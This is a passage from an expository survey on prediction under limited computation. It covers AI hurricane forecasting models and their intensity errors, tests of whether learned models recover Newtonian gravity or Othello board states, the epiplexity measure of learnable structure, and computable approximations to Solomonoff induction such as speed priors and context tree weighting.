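DeepMind's model had the lowest track error of any forecast three days ahead and roughly matched HAFS-A on wind speed. HAFS-A simulates the inner core in much finer detail, so this match suggests that the coarse description still contains much of what is predictable about intensity. DeepMind's paper on the model, quoted in *WeatherNext* in the newsletter earthstuff, similarly concludes that coarse atmospheric data hold more information about intensity than researchers had recognised.

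In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model had an average track error of 162 km after five days, against 207 km for the official forecast and 252 km for the European physics-based model. But HAFS-A predicted wind speed better at five days, with an error of 12.0 knots against 16.7 knots for DeepMind's model. The fine detail that DeepMind's model lacks may matter for predicting wind speed. The comparison uses only 49 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms.

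The Center's forecasters first used AI models in their daily work in the 2025 season, so the official forecast wasn't purely human. The evaluation also wasn't fully independent, because Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote DeepMind's paper, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026). A separate evaluation in *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) supports the intensity result, with an average error of 10.7 knots for both DeepMind's model and the official forecast across the two ocean basins in 2025.

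DeepMind's model continued to lead on storm tracks in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through 6 September. They come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who co-wrote DeepMind's paper. DeepMind's track errors were the lowest of any publicly available model, and up to 30% below the official forecast's at five days. On intensity, it was only about as accurate as the official forecast. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a method that blends several models and corrects their known biases.

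### Why the European model's storms were too weak

The European Centre also has a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). In 2025 it predicted storm tracks better than the official forecast, but Local 10 reports that it had no skill in predicting intensity. On some measures it did worse than the baseline. Allen and colleagues found that its wind forecasts for 70 storms around the world had an average error of 28.9 knots and an average bias of −28.8 knots. The two figures are almost equal in size because nearly every forecast was too low.

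AIFS makes intense storms too weak partly because its grid is too coarse to represent the inner core. It also learned from ERA5, a coarse reconstruction in which intense storms are already too weak, so a network that reproduces ERA5 well will also produce weak storms. DeepMind trained its model on the recorded wind speeds as well as ERA5.

A further cause is the way AIFS learns to forecast several days ahead. Its training minimises squared error, which favours an average when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a storm lowers the air pressure at its centre by 40 hectopascals (hPa), and three days ahead it is equally likely to be at any of four well-separated places. A forecast of the full 40 hPa drop at one of them has an expected squared error of 2,400, summed over the four places. A forecast of a 10 hPa drop at all four has an expected squared error of only 1,200, although no such storm could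 occur. The training therefore favours a blurred storm, which can still be a good guide to the average position.

Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, tested this explanation with three versions of a network very similar to AIFS. All three first learned from ERA5 to predict the weather six hours ahead. The first version had no further training, while the second continued training on the European Centre's operational analyses, still predicting only six hours ahead. The third continued on the same analyses but learned to forecast up to three days ahead by feeding its own predictions back in. The operational AIFS also learned through this procedure, called rollout.

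On storms from 2022 to 2024, the version that stopped after ERA5 had track errors similar to those of the Centre's physics-based model, but its storms were too weak within 12 hours. The version with rollout predicted tracks much better but still made storms far too weak. The version without rollout kept most of the improvement in tracks, and beyond 36 hours it predicted central pressure better than the physics-based model. For Cyclone Mocha in 2023, this version forecast a central pressure of 946 hPa four days ahead, and the observed pressure was 944. The physics-based model forecast 959, and the version with rollout forecast 971.

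The networks with and without rollout had the same grid and both minimised squared error, so the difference between them came from how far ahead they were trained to predict. A storm's position is fairly certain six hours ahead, so averaging blurs the storm only a little. However, removing rollout reduces accuracy on general measures of the weather. The experiment measured intensity by central pressure, which is less affected by a coarse grid than wind speed is, so it doesn't show that AIFS could predict the strongest winds without further help.

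In August 2026 the European Centre described a way to correct AIFS's forecasts of storm intensity without changing AIFS. Allen and colleagues trained a second system, AIFS-TC, to predict the errors in those forecasts. It uses AIFS's forecast of the atmosphere around the storm and basic information about the storm available when the forecast begins. They trained it on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on storms from 2025.

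The correction cut the average wind error from 28.9 to 10.8 knots. DeepMind's model had an average error of 10.2 knots, but the difference was not statistically significant. The bias shrank to −1.9 knots. Adding 29 knots to every forecast would also have removed most of the average bias, but not the errors on the most dangerous storms. When winds strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day, AIFS always underestimated them, by an average of 71.1 knots. AIFS-TC reduced the average error to 20.9 knots, close to the official forecast's 20.1.

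A correction can't add information about a storm's future that its inputs lack. Most of AIFS's error therefore came from a poor model of the information it had, as with the crude 80% model of the repeating coin. The extra information about the storm's current strength may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (Gomez, Poulain-Auzeau and colleagues, 2025) found that even linear models could extract information about future intensity from coarse AI forecasts, beyond what the starting conditions contained.

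All the forecasts, including those by humans, still underestimated the intensity of the fastest-strengthening storms by about 20 knots on average. AIFS-TC doesn't directly observe the inner core or the ocean below, which may hold the missing information. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding satellite images and ocean heat measurements. In August the system was still a prototype, and running it in real time was one of the next steps.

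Choosing the inputs for the correction was partly automated. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, designed 112 features of the forecasts and built the system from Allen's instructions, but Allen decided which data it could use and how to judge the result. Claude's first version was overcomplicated, and simplifying it didn't reduce accuracy.

### Small errors that fail to grow

Good forecasts don't guarantee that a learned model responds to small disturbances as the atmosphere does. The atmosphere is thought to be less forgiving than a simple chaotic system, where better measurements can always extend a forecast, because errors in the atmosphere spread faster at smaller scales. As an illustration, suppose an error takes one day to spread from motions 500 km across to motions 1,000 km across, half a day to spread from 250 km to 500 km, and so on, with the time halving at each smaller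 scale. Even an error that starts at the smallest imaginable scale then reaches 1,000 km after

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 days.

Measuring finer detail extends the forecast by less and less, and never past two days. The real limit for weather is longer, but meteorologists expect one for the same reason. They call this limit the butterfly effect, using the term in a stricter sense than the popular one.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) compares physics-based and learned models by starting each from slightly different conditions. In the physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The learned models lacked this rapid growth. Larger differences grew exponentially over several days in both kinds of model.

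Tobias Selz and George Craig had found the same failure in two well-known learned models, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, which each produce a single forecast. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models trained to produce a range of outcomes instead. In these models, errors spread correctly from smaller to larger scales over time, but the models still had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors.

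The failure need not harm everyday forecasts, which start from much larger errors than these tests do. It matters more when someone uses a learned model to decide whether better weather instruments would be worth the money, because a model without the early burst would make ever more precise measurements look more valuable than they are. Physics-based models don't have this problem, because their built-in equations apply to disturbances of every size the grid can represent, including sizes that never made much difference to past forecasts.

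Learned models also did well at the unusual task of predicting earlier weather from later weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* treats this as a puzzle, since physical arguments suggest that errors should grow even faster backwards than forwards. It remains unclear whether the models have found a real regularity or merely avoid the difficulty by smoothing.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

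Planetary orbits are a cleaner test of what a model has learned than weather is, because nobody knows every rule that governs a hurricane. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate planets moving around a sun, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict their positions from 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

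Under Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they will move relative to one another. If the network had organised its predictions around these quantities, it should be able to learn a new, simple function of them from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues tested this by training the network further on each of 100 small datasets built from such functions. They compared it with a reference model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

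They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples, and the network's other predictions were poor. They then used a larger set of 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)). The same search applied to the reference model found the correct law every time.

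The comparison favours the reference model in one respect, because the force depends on the planets' masses and that model received them directly. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, since a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move. Its mass could show up in the slight movement of the sun, but Vafa and colleagues recorded positions in steps of about 0.014 astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the sun is one unit). A planet like Jupiter displaces its sun by about 0.005 units, a third of a step. A network that predicts only positions can therefore discard the planets' masses with almost no loss of accuracy.

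Missing masses don't explain all the errors. A predictor that used Newton's law but guessed the masses would still predict a weaker force at greater distances, yet three of the five formulas don't include distance. In our solar system, the example forces should also have revealed how strongly the sun pulls each planet. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network didn't apply one law of gravity across these tasks, but weaker evidence about how much of Newton's description it could have recovered from its data.

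Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on records of moves from the board game Othello, where the complete state is the arrangement of pieces on the board. The networks' top choice for the next move was legal about 90% of the time. When they then trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. On new tasks, the networks also tended to give similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves.

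Causal states avoid this problem by grouping pasts according to their entire futures. Two Othello boards can allow the same moves now but different moves later. A network that merged such boards completely would eventually make worse predictions, so training on whole games puts some pressure on it to keep them apart. But the score for any one move depends only on the distinctions that affect that move, and a network can pass many tests with an incomplete representation of the board.

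Different kinds of network performed differently on a simpler task. A marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions, and the network sees only the moves. Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label, trained the networks on a few labelled examples, and measured how often each network gave the same answer for two sequences ending at the same position. Earlier training on the moves raised this rate from 27% to 48% for the transformer, from 26% to 57% for Mamba, and from 46% to 78% for the LSTM, an older recurrent network. Learning to predict the moves had therefore taught the networks something about position, though not enough to use it consistently. All of them always chose legal moves, which is weak evidence that they tracked position because staying put is legal everywhere.

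How a network groups its inputs matters when someone adapts it to a new task. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to report other facts about the board, such as which player had more pieces, the networks whose answers followed the true board more closely did better.

Building some physics into a network can change what it learns about orbits. Vafa and colleagues contrast their result with 2023 work by Lemos and colleagues, who built Newton's laws of motion into a network before training it on orbital data. That network did recover the law of gravity. It already had the relation between force and motion, so it only had to learn from the data how the force depends on mass and distance.

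## How much structure can a predictor with limited computation extract?

The extra loss from discarding information is the gap above H(Y|X), the best loss a predictor can reach with the whole past and unlimited computing time. For some data, no predictor that anyone could run comes close to H(Y|X).

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long one that looks random. The software library JAX, for example, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, and a predictor sees the first half. Almost certainly only one seed could have produced that half, and the seed determines the rest, so H(Y|X) is practically zero. The seed is also a lossless 128-bit summary of the first half. But finding it by trying all 2¹²⁸ seeds would take about ten trillion years at a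 billion billion seeds per second. If the generator is good, there is no shortcut, and any predictor fast enough to be useful loses about 1 bit on each of the remaining 500,000 bits.

Cryptographers call a method fast if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length (polynomial time). A generator is pseudorandom if no fast method can tell its output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any power of 1/k as the seed length k grows. Equivalently, no fast predictor can guess the next bit with more than a negligible advantage over chance.

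Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, but cryptographers can build them from any one-way function. A one-way function is fast to compute, but given its output for a random input, any fast method has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, since no one knows a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Most modern cryptography relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

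### Splitting data within a time limit

To measure what a predictor with limited time can learn, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, adapt the two-part code. They admit only programs that can calculate the probability of any given string of n bits, and draw random samples, each within T(n) steps. Among these, P* is the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E averages over everything the source X might produce. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, and its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy:

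S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

In most uses X is a whole dataset. Suppose a source prints words chosen at random from a fixed list of 50,000 invented words, each made of eight random letters. A program that contains the list has a loss of 15.6 bits per word, while one that treats the letters as random has a loss of 37.6. The list adds at most 1.9 million bits to the program, and within 100,000 words it reduces the loss by more than that. For a dataset of a billion words, the best program therefore includes the list, which counts as structure, and only the choice of words counts as entropy. For a dataset of ten words, the best program leaves the list out, and the epiplexity is close to zero.

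A million fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program gives every string the same probability. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom data look the same to any polynomial-time predictor. If a generator stretches a random seed to n bits, and no fast test distinguishes its output from coin flips with an advantage above ε, then

H ≥ n − 2 − nε and S ≤ c + nε,

where c is a small constant.

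To save t bits on a string, a program must give it at least 2ᵗ times the probability it would have under coin flips. Probabilities sum to 1, so a program can do this for at most one string in 2ᵗ. If it did so noticeably more often for pseudorandom strings, checking for the saving would be a fast way to distinguish them from coin flips, which pseudorandomness rules out. The average saving is therefore at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 bit, plus nε. This is too small to offset the extra length of a longer program, so the epiplexity stays low.

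This result requires a random seed. If everyone knew the seed, a short program could contain it and print the data exactly. With a random seed, the million bits in the earlier example have 128 bits of ordinary entropy but about a million bits of time-bounded entropy. Deterministic processing cannot increase ordinary entropy, so the difference comes entirely from the limit on computation.

Finzi and colleagues also prove that sources with unbounded epiplexity exist if one-way functions do. Their proof uses a family of sources, each of which has its own secret key and prints a random input followed by the output of a scrambling function that depends on the key. A program that contains the key can predict the output. Any one program without it can predict well for only a negligible fraction of the keys, because otherwise it would break the function. There are too few short programs to cover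 all the keys, so for at least one key, no short program predicts the output well.

This guarantee is very modest, because the argument works only for programs up to about log n bits long, and log₂ n is about 40 for a trillion bits of data. The limit arises because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length, while we assume only that the fraction of keys each program covers shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. The proof also doesn't identify the key, so it gives no example of such a source.

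Finzi and colleagues compare their measure with an earlier measure of usable information, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020. The earlier measure starts from the lowest expected log loss within a chosen family of models, such as all those that run within a time limit. Pseudorandom data is also unpredictable by this measure, but the loss doesn't include the bits needed to describe the model, so there is no counterpart to epiplexity. In the example of the invented words, the loss would be 15.6 bits per word even for a dataset of ten words, because the family already includes the program with the right list.

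Finzi and colleagues also object that the earlier measure ignores the time needed to find a good model. Their own estimates include training time, but their formal definition doesn't, since it allows the program that contains the secret key even though no fast method could work out the key from the data.

### Estimating structure from training runs

Nobody can search all the programs that run within a given time, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They describe each network by its training process, because listing its parameters would greatly overstate what it has learned. Even before training, a network with 100 million parameters takes 3.2 billion bits to store at 32 bits each. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens (the symbols or pieces of words it processes) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and applying it to M further tokens takes about 2NM. The total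 must stay within the time limit. They train networks of many sizes and keep the one with the shortest total code.

The simpler of their two estimates starts from the length of the prequential code, the sum of the network's losses during training, which covers both the data and the trained network. Subtracting the trained network's loss on the same data should leave the information in the network:

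|P| ≈ Σᵢ [loss of the network at step i − loss of the final network], both on item i.

On a chart, this is the area between the loss curve and its final value. If the loss falls linearly from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is 3 million bits. On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls almost at once, so both areas are small.

The subtraction isn't rigorous, because each code length is only an upper limit on the shortest possible one, and the difference between two upper limits can be larger or smaller than the true difference. If the measured lengths are 100 and 80 bits but the shortest are 90 and 60, the estimate is 20 bits when the answer is 30. Even with exact lengths, the argument would show only that a short description of the network exists, and decoding it could take far longer than the time limit allows.

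The second estimate uses an explicit code for a network called the student. Only the sender has access to the teacher, which is usually a network trained on real data. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained students and the same random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of samples from the student. The sender picks one so that, on average, the picks follow the teacher's probabilities, and transmits only its number. Both then train their students on that sample and repeat the process.

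Each message takes about as many bits as the KL divergence D(teacher‖student), plus a small overhead. If the student gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.6, a batch of 1,000 flips takes about 29 bits plus the overhead, whereas describing 1,000 particular flips would take about 971 bits. Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, further samples need almost no bits, however random the data are.

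In practice researchers only calculate the length of this code, because sending it would require searching through a number of samples that grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Finzi and colleagues found the calculation 2 to 10 times slower than ordinary training. The loss-curve estimate was typically several times larger than the calculated length, but the two correlated well, especially among similar datasets.

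In *Requential Coding* (July 2026), Qiu, Finzi and colleagues developed the second method further, so this isn't an independent check. They trained networks with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens. Their code used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than the prequential code, and encoding the whole student took less than 4 bits per parameter. Larger networks needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, despite having more parameters. The code still includes anything the student learned early and later forgot, so its length can only grow during training.

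Even an explicit code doesn't determine the epiplexity. It gives an upper bound on the sum of structure and entropy, but a better program might divide that sum differently.

### Three cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together at every step. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of 64 cells from their state 48 steps earlier. The test set had 100 million output tokens.

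| Rule | A cell's next value | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | Close to maximal | Low |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

The starting state determines the final one under all three rules, so H(Y|X) is always zero. Rule 15 moves the pattern one place to the right at each step and flips every cell. After 48 steps the flips cancel, and the networks quickly learned the shift that remains. The loss never fell under rule 30, but under rule 54 it kept falling slowly during training, which is the sign of high epiplexity.

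The result for rule 30 is evidence about these networks more than about limited computation in general. Simulating 48 steps of 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, far less work than a transformer does to make one such prediction. A short program with a loop would therefore predict the outputs of all three rules perfectly within the time limit. By the formal definition, all three datasets should have low epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that using one kind of network is a source of error, though they expect it to be minor in most cases. They also allow versions of the definition restricted to a particular class of models, and those versions fit the experiment better.

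### The same data in a different order

Ordinary entropy doesn't depend on which of two variables is predicted first, since H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y). The order can matter when the predictor has limited time. Let X be random and let Y = f(X), where f is a one-way function that gives each input a different output. Predicting Y from X is easy. But if a fast predictor gave the right X a good probability after seeing Y, we could use it to invert f by sampling from its predictions. Finzi and colleagues use this to prove that time-bounded entropy is higher when Y is predicted first, by a margin that grows faster than any multiple of log n. A fast model that predicts well when X comes first therefore can't give probabilities in both orders that satisfy Bayes' theorem.

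They also tested the effect with eight steps of rule 30, which many believe is hard to reverse. Transformers predicted the later state from the earlier one as well as possible, but always fell short in the other direction.

Chess games gave a less extreme case. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers with 1 million to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of games from the website Lichess. Some networks read the moves first and then the final board, which is easy to compute from the moves. Others read the final board first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The two orders gave similar results with small computing budgets, but with larger ones the board-first order had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity.

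Finzi and colleagues then trained a network of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks were about equally accurate on chess puzzles with a difficulty rating above 2000, but the board-first network was significantly better at judging which side had the stronger position, with nine possible grades. They attribute this to a richer representation of the board. However, some of the advantage may come from the board-first network's earlier training, which was more similar in format to the grading task because both show the board first and require predicting what follows.

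### When prediction takes more than generation

A novelist can choose the murderer first and then write the clues. To predict the name on the last page, a reader has to work out the murderer from the clues, which the novelist never had to do. Finzi and colleagues take this example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and test the idea on two simple data sources.

In the first experiment, rule 30 was run for four steps on 32 cells, and up to five of the starting cells were hidden from the network. With h cells hidden, there are 2ʰ possible starting states, and the network reached the best possible loss of h bits. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with the network running every possible starting state forward and dropping those that disagree with the output so far, whereas the program that generated the data ran the rule only once.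 Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells.

The second source drew a random table that gave, for each of eight symbols, the probabilities of the next symbol, and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The network received the table with some entries missing, followed by the sequence. It could look up the probabilities it had been given, but had to estimate the missing ones by counting what followed each symbol, which the generating program never does. Networks learned to look up probabilities before they learned to count, and their final loss matched the best achievable by doing both. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was, because the network needed both methods only in that case.

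These cases suggest that the best predictor can be much longer than the program that produced its data. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer it can be, but they haven't proved it.

A predictor may also need extra structure because it doesn't have enough computation to follow the steps that produced the data. In the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, simple rules create gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and collide in regular ways. A predictor without time to simulate every step can track the gliders instead, but its program must then describe them and their collisions.

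To look for this effect, Finzi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting 64 steps of rule 54. One group of networks predicted the final state directly, while the other wrote out the state after every four steps. At first the direct approach gave shorter total descriptions, and epiplexity rose with the computing budget. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step approach suddenly became better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Writing out only two, four or eight stages gave no advantage. The direct networks had probably learned about many kinds of gliders, whereas the step-by-step ones had learned the rule itself. The measurements fit this explanation, but they don't show what the networks had represented internally.

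Chess has the same contrast on a larger scale. A short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but it would take impossibly long. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned only from the rules and games against itself, yet its network has tens of millions of parameters.

### Is more structure more useful?

Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity as a guide to choosing training data, arguing that a network can reuse structure in new tasks. They compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was random. Qiu and colleagues also ranked text above images, with random and repetitive strings far below both.

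For larger datasets they use published formulas for how a network's loss falls with more data. If the part of the loss that more data can remove is (D₀/D)^β after D training tokens, and computing power is no obstacle, the loss-curve estimate for a dataset of M tokens is

S = β/(1−β) · D₀^β · M^(1−β).

With their constants for text, a trillion tokens have about 90 billion bits of epiplexity, or 11 gigabytes, and about 2.7 trillion bits of entropy. A trillion pixels from 32-by-32 images have only about 5 billion bits of epiplexity. These epiplexity estimates have the weaknesses of the loss-curve method, but they are far larger than the roughly 40 bits one would expect from the theorem for a trillion bits of data.

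The evidence that high epiplexity makes data more useful is suggestive at best. Finzi and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which a method for selecting text had improved language models' results on other tasks. They found that the selected text also had higher epiplexity. But the method favours text on which the loss is falling fastest, which tends to enlarge the area under the loss curve, so the higher estimate partly reflects how the text was selected. They also stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure and doesn't guarantee that any of it will help with a particular task.

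*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) gives concrete examples of this gap for a formula that other researchers use during training in place of epiplexity because it takes less computation. The paper constructs two representations of the same data that score identically on this formula, although one allows perfect classification and the other allows only guessing. It also reports experiments with networks trained on photographs. A simple predictor removed 84% of the error in predicting one network's representations of new images, compared with 19% for another network. The first network was nevertheless less accurate at recognising objects, at 3.3% compared with 7.0%. These results concern the substitute formula and don't establish how well epiplexity, as originally defined, tracks usefulness.

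The epiplexity of data can also depend on what information the predictor already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to simulated market crises. A risk model given only the simulated prices has to learn from them how crises unfold, but if it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices can collapse. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses mutual information with the environment when a benchmark reveals the environment's true state, and the time-limited code when it doesn't.

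### Keeping what one has time to use

Discarding information can improve predictions when computing time is limited, but never when it is unlimited. Suppose the past is the product of two large primes, and the future is the last digit of the smaller one. A predictor that keeps only the smaller prime knows the digit with certainty. The product determines that prime, but as far as anyone knows, a fast predictor given only the product can't do noticeably better than guessing among 1, 3, 7 and 9. Replacing the product with the smaller prime therefore reduces a fast predictor's loss by about 2 bits, although someone must have found the prime first, for example by choosing it before multiplying.

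The information worth keeping therefore depends on the predictor's computing budget as well as on the data. A predictor with unlimited time should reduce half a million pseudorandom bits to the 128-bit seed, whereas one that must run fast can discard them all. Under rule 54, a predictor that can simulate every step needs the exact state of every cell, but one that can't may do better to record where the gliders are. No general method yet exists for finding the best summary for a given budget. Finzi and colleagues mention versions of sufficient statistics and the information bottleneck that take computation into account as possible future work.

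## How close do direct approximations of the ideal predictor come?

The neural networks described so far draw little on Solomonoff induction. Another approach is to restrict the ideal predictor until a computer can run it. Putnam's argument shows that there is a limit to what any such restriction can achieve. Putnam aimed it at the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's search for a formal rule for learning from experience, but it applies to every predictor a computer can run.

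The sequence that defeats a predictor can be simple. Suppose a predictor gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2), and a program always prints the face with the lower probability, or heads if there is a tie. The first flip is heads, which raises the probability of heads to 2/3, so the second flip is tails. The counts are then equal again, so the program alternates between heads and tails forever. A predictor that used the previous flip would soon do well on this sequence, but the same method would produce another sequence that defeats that predictor.

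Approximating Solomonoff induction more closely doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to decide when to stop the calculation. Sterkenburg points out that if a computer can follow the stopping rule, the result is another computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computer can follow the rule, no computer can run the method either.

### Powerful predictors must be complicated

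Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, used the same construction to show how complicated a powerful predictor has to be. Each of Legg's predictors predicts a specific next bit, and it learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. A short predictor can learn some very complicated sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however long and random its beginning.

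But no short predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. A program can print a sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the routine that reverses its predictions takes 100, the whole program takes 1,100 bits. To learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can print, a predictor must therefore be at least n bits long, minus a constant.

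Legg also proved that for large enough n, nobody can prove that any particular predictor has this power. Suppose someone could do so for n = 1,000,000. A short program could then search through all proofs and print the first predictor that a proof shows to be powerful enough. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which is a contradiction, because a predictor this powerful has no description much shorter than a million bits. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible at around n = 1,000.

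These theorems are less discouraging than they sound, because the sequences that require complicated predictors take extremely long to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence that some program prints fast enough to reach the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps. But that predictor has to run every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, so it is far too slow to use.

### Charging programs for their running time

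A search can divide its time so that short programs get more of it. It proceeds in phases, and in phase i it runs every program of at most i bits for

2^(i − length of the program) steps.

In phase 20, each ten-bit program gets 1,024 steps and each 20-bit program gets one. A program that needs twice as many steps to print the data therefore succeeds one phase later, as it would if it were one bit longer. The first k phases take about (k − 1) · 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps in total.

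A speed prior builds this exchange rate into the weights. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed

S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p,x),

where the sum covers all programs p that print x, |p| is the program's length and t(p,x) is the number of steps it takes. The argument behind the mixture bound shows that the total loss on x is at most |p| + log₂ t(p,x) for any such program. If a 1,000-bit program takes n² steps to print n bits, the loss over the first million bits is at most about 1,040 bits, compared with 1,000 for Solomonoff induction. Filan and colleagues proved a similar result for random sources. If a program can calculate the source's probabilities in polynomial time, the extra expected loss grows only with the logarithm of n.

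Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior, from 2002, counts each bit of a program's length roughly twice. A program that prints a run of coin flips must contain their outcomes, and double-counting those bits makes the proof for random sources fail. Filan and colleagues could prove good performance only for sequences that a fast program prints without any randomness.

Both priors are computable, but approximating them can take impractically long. In the worst case, the time for Schmidhuber's prior grows exponentially with the length of the data. For 50 bits without any pattern, the search takes about 100 phases, or 2.5 × 10³² steps, which would take eight million years at a billion billion steps per second. For the newer prior, the only known upper bound on this time is doubly exponential, because long programs that run quickly keep a significant share of the weight. If a fast program generates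 the data, the times fall to polynomial for Schmidhuber's prior and exponential for the newer one.

No method computes either prior in polynomial time on all data, as Putnam's construction shows. If one did, a polynomial-time program could use it to print the less probable bit at each step. The prior would get every bit of that sequence wrong, which contradicts the requirement that it learn the sequence with few mistakes.

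An earlier method by Vladimir Vovk runs in polynomial time, but its user must set limits on the hypotheses' length and running time in advance. It has no guarantee for sources that exceed those limits.

### Averaging over every suffix tree

Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, restricts the hypotheses much further and runs very fast. Each hypothesis is a suffix tree, which gives the next bit a probability that depends on the most recent bits. One tree might use a single probability if the last bit was 1, but a probability that depends on the bit before it if the last bit was 0. The trees use at most the last D bits. There are 458,330 of them for D = 5, and the number roughly squares each time D increases by one.

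Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, describe how the method averages over all of them exactly. It keeps a count of the 0s and 1s that followed each context of up to D bits. If a context has preceded a zeros and b ones, its estimate for another 1 is

(b + ½)/(a + b + 1).

Multiplying these estimates over all the bits that followed the context gives their joint probability, KT. (The letters stand for Krichevsky and Trofimov, who proposed the estimate.) The method then combines the contexts, starting from the longest:

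P(context) = ½ · KT(context) + ½ · P(0 + context) · P(1 + context).

The first term uses the current context as it is, and the second extends it one bit further into the past. Contexts of the full length D use KT alone. At the empty context, the formula gives the weighted average over every suffix tree, with more weight on smaller trees. Each new bit changes only the D + 1 contexts that match the most recent bits, so the computation per bit grows in proportion to D.

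With D = 1 there are just two trees, one that ignores the past and one that uses the last bit, and each has a prior weight of 1/2. Suppose the data begin with a 0, which serves only as context, and continue 10101010. The tree that ignores the past sees four 0s and four 1s, and gives this run a probability of about 0.00107. The other tree sees a 1 after every 0, four times, and a 0 after every 1, also four times. Each of these groups has a probability of

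1/2 · 3/4 · 5/6 · 7/8 ≈ 0.273,

and their product is about 0.0748. That favours the second tree by exactly 70 to 1. After a 0, the second tree gives another 1 a probability of 4.5/5 = 0.9 and the first gives it 0.5, so the mixture gives it about 0.894. The mixture has lost 4.7 bits on the eight symbols, compared with 9.9 for the tree that ignores the past.

The loss has a limit that holds for every sequence. Compared with a tree that has ℓ leaves and the best possible fixed probabilities, the extra loss over n bits (for n of at least ℓ) is at most

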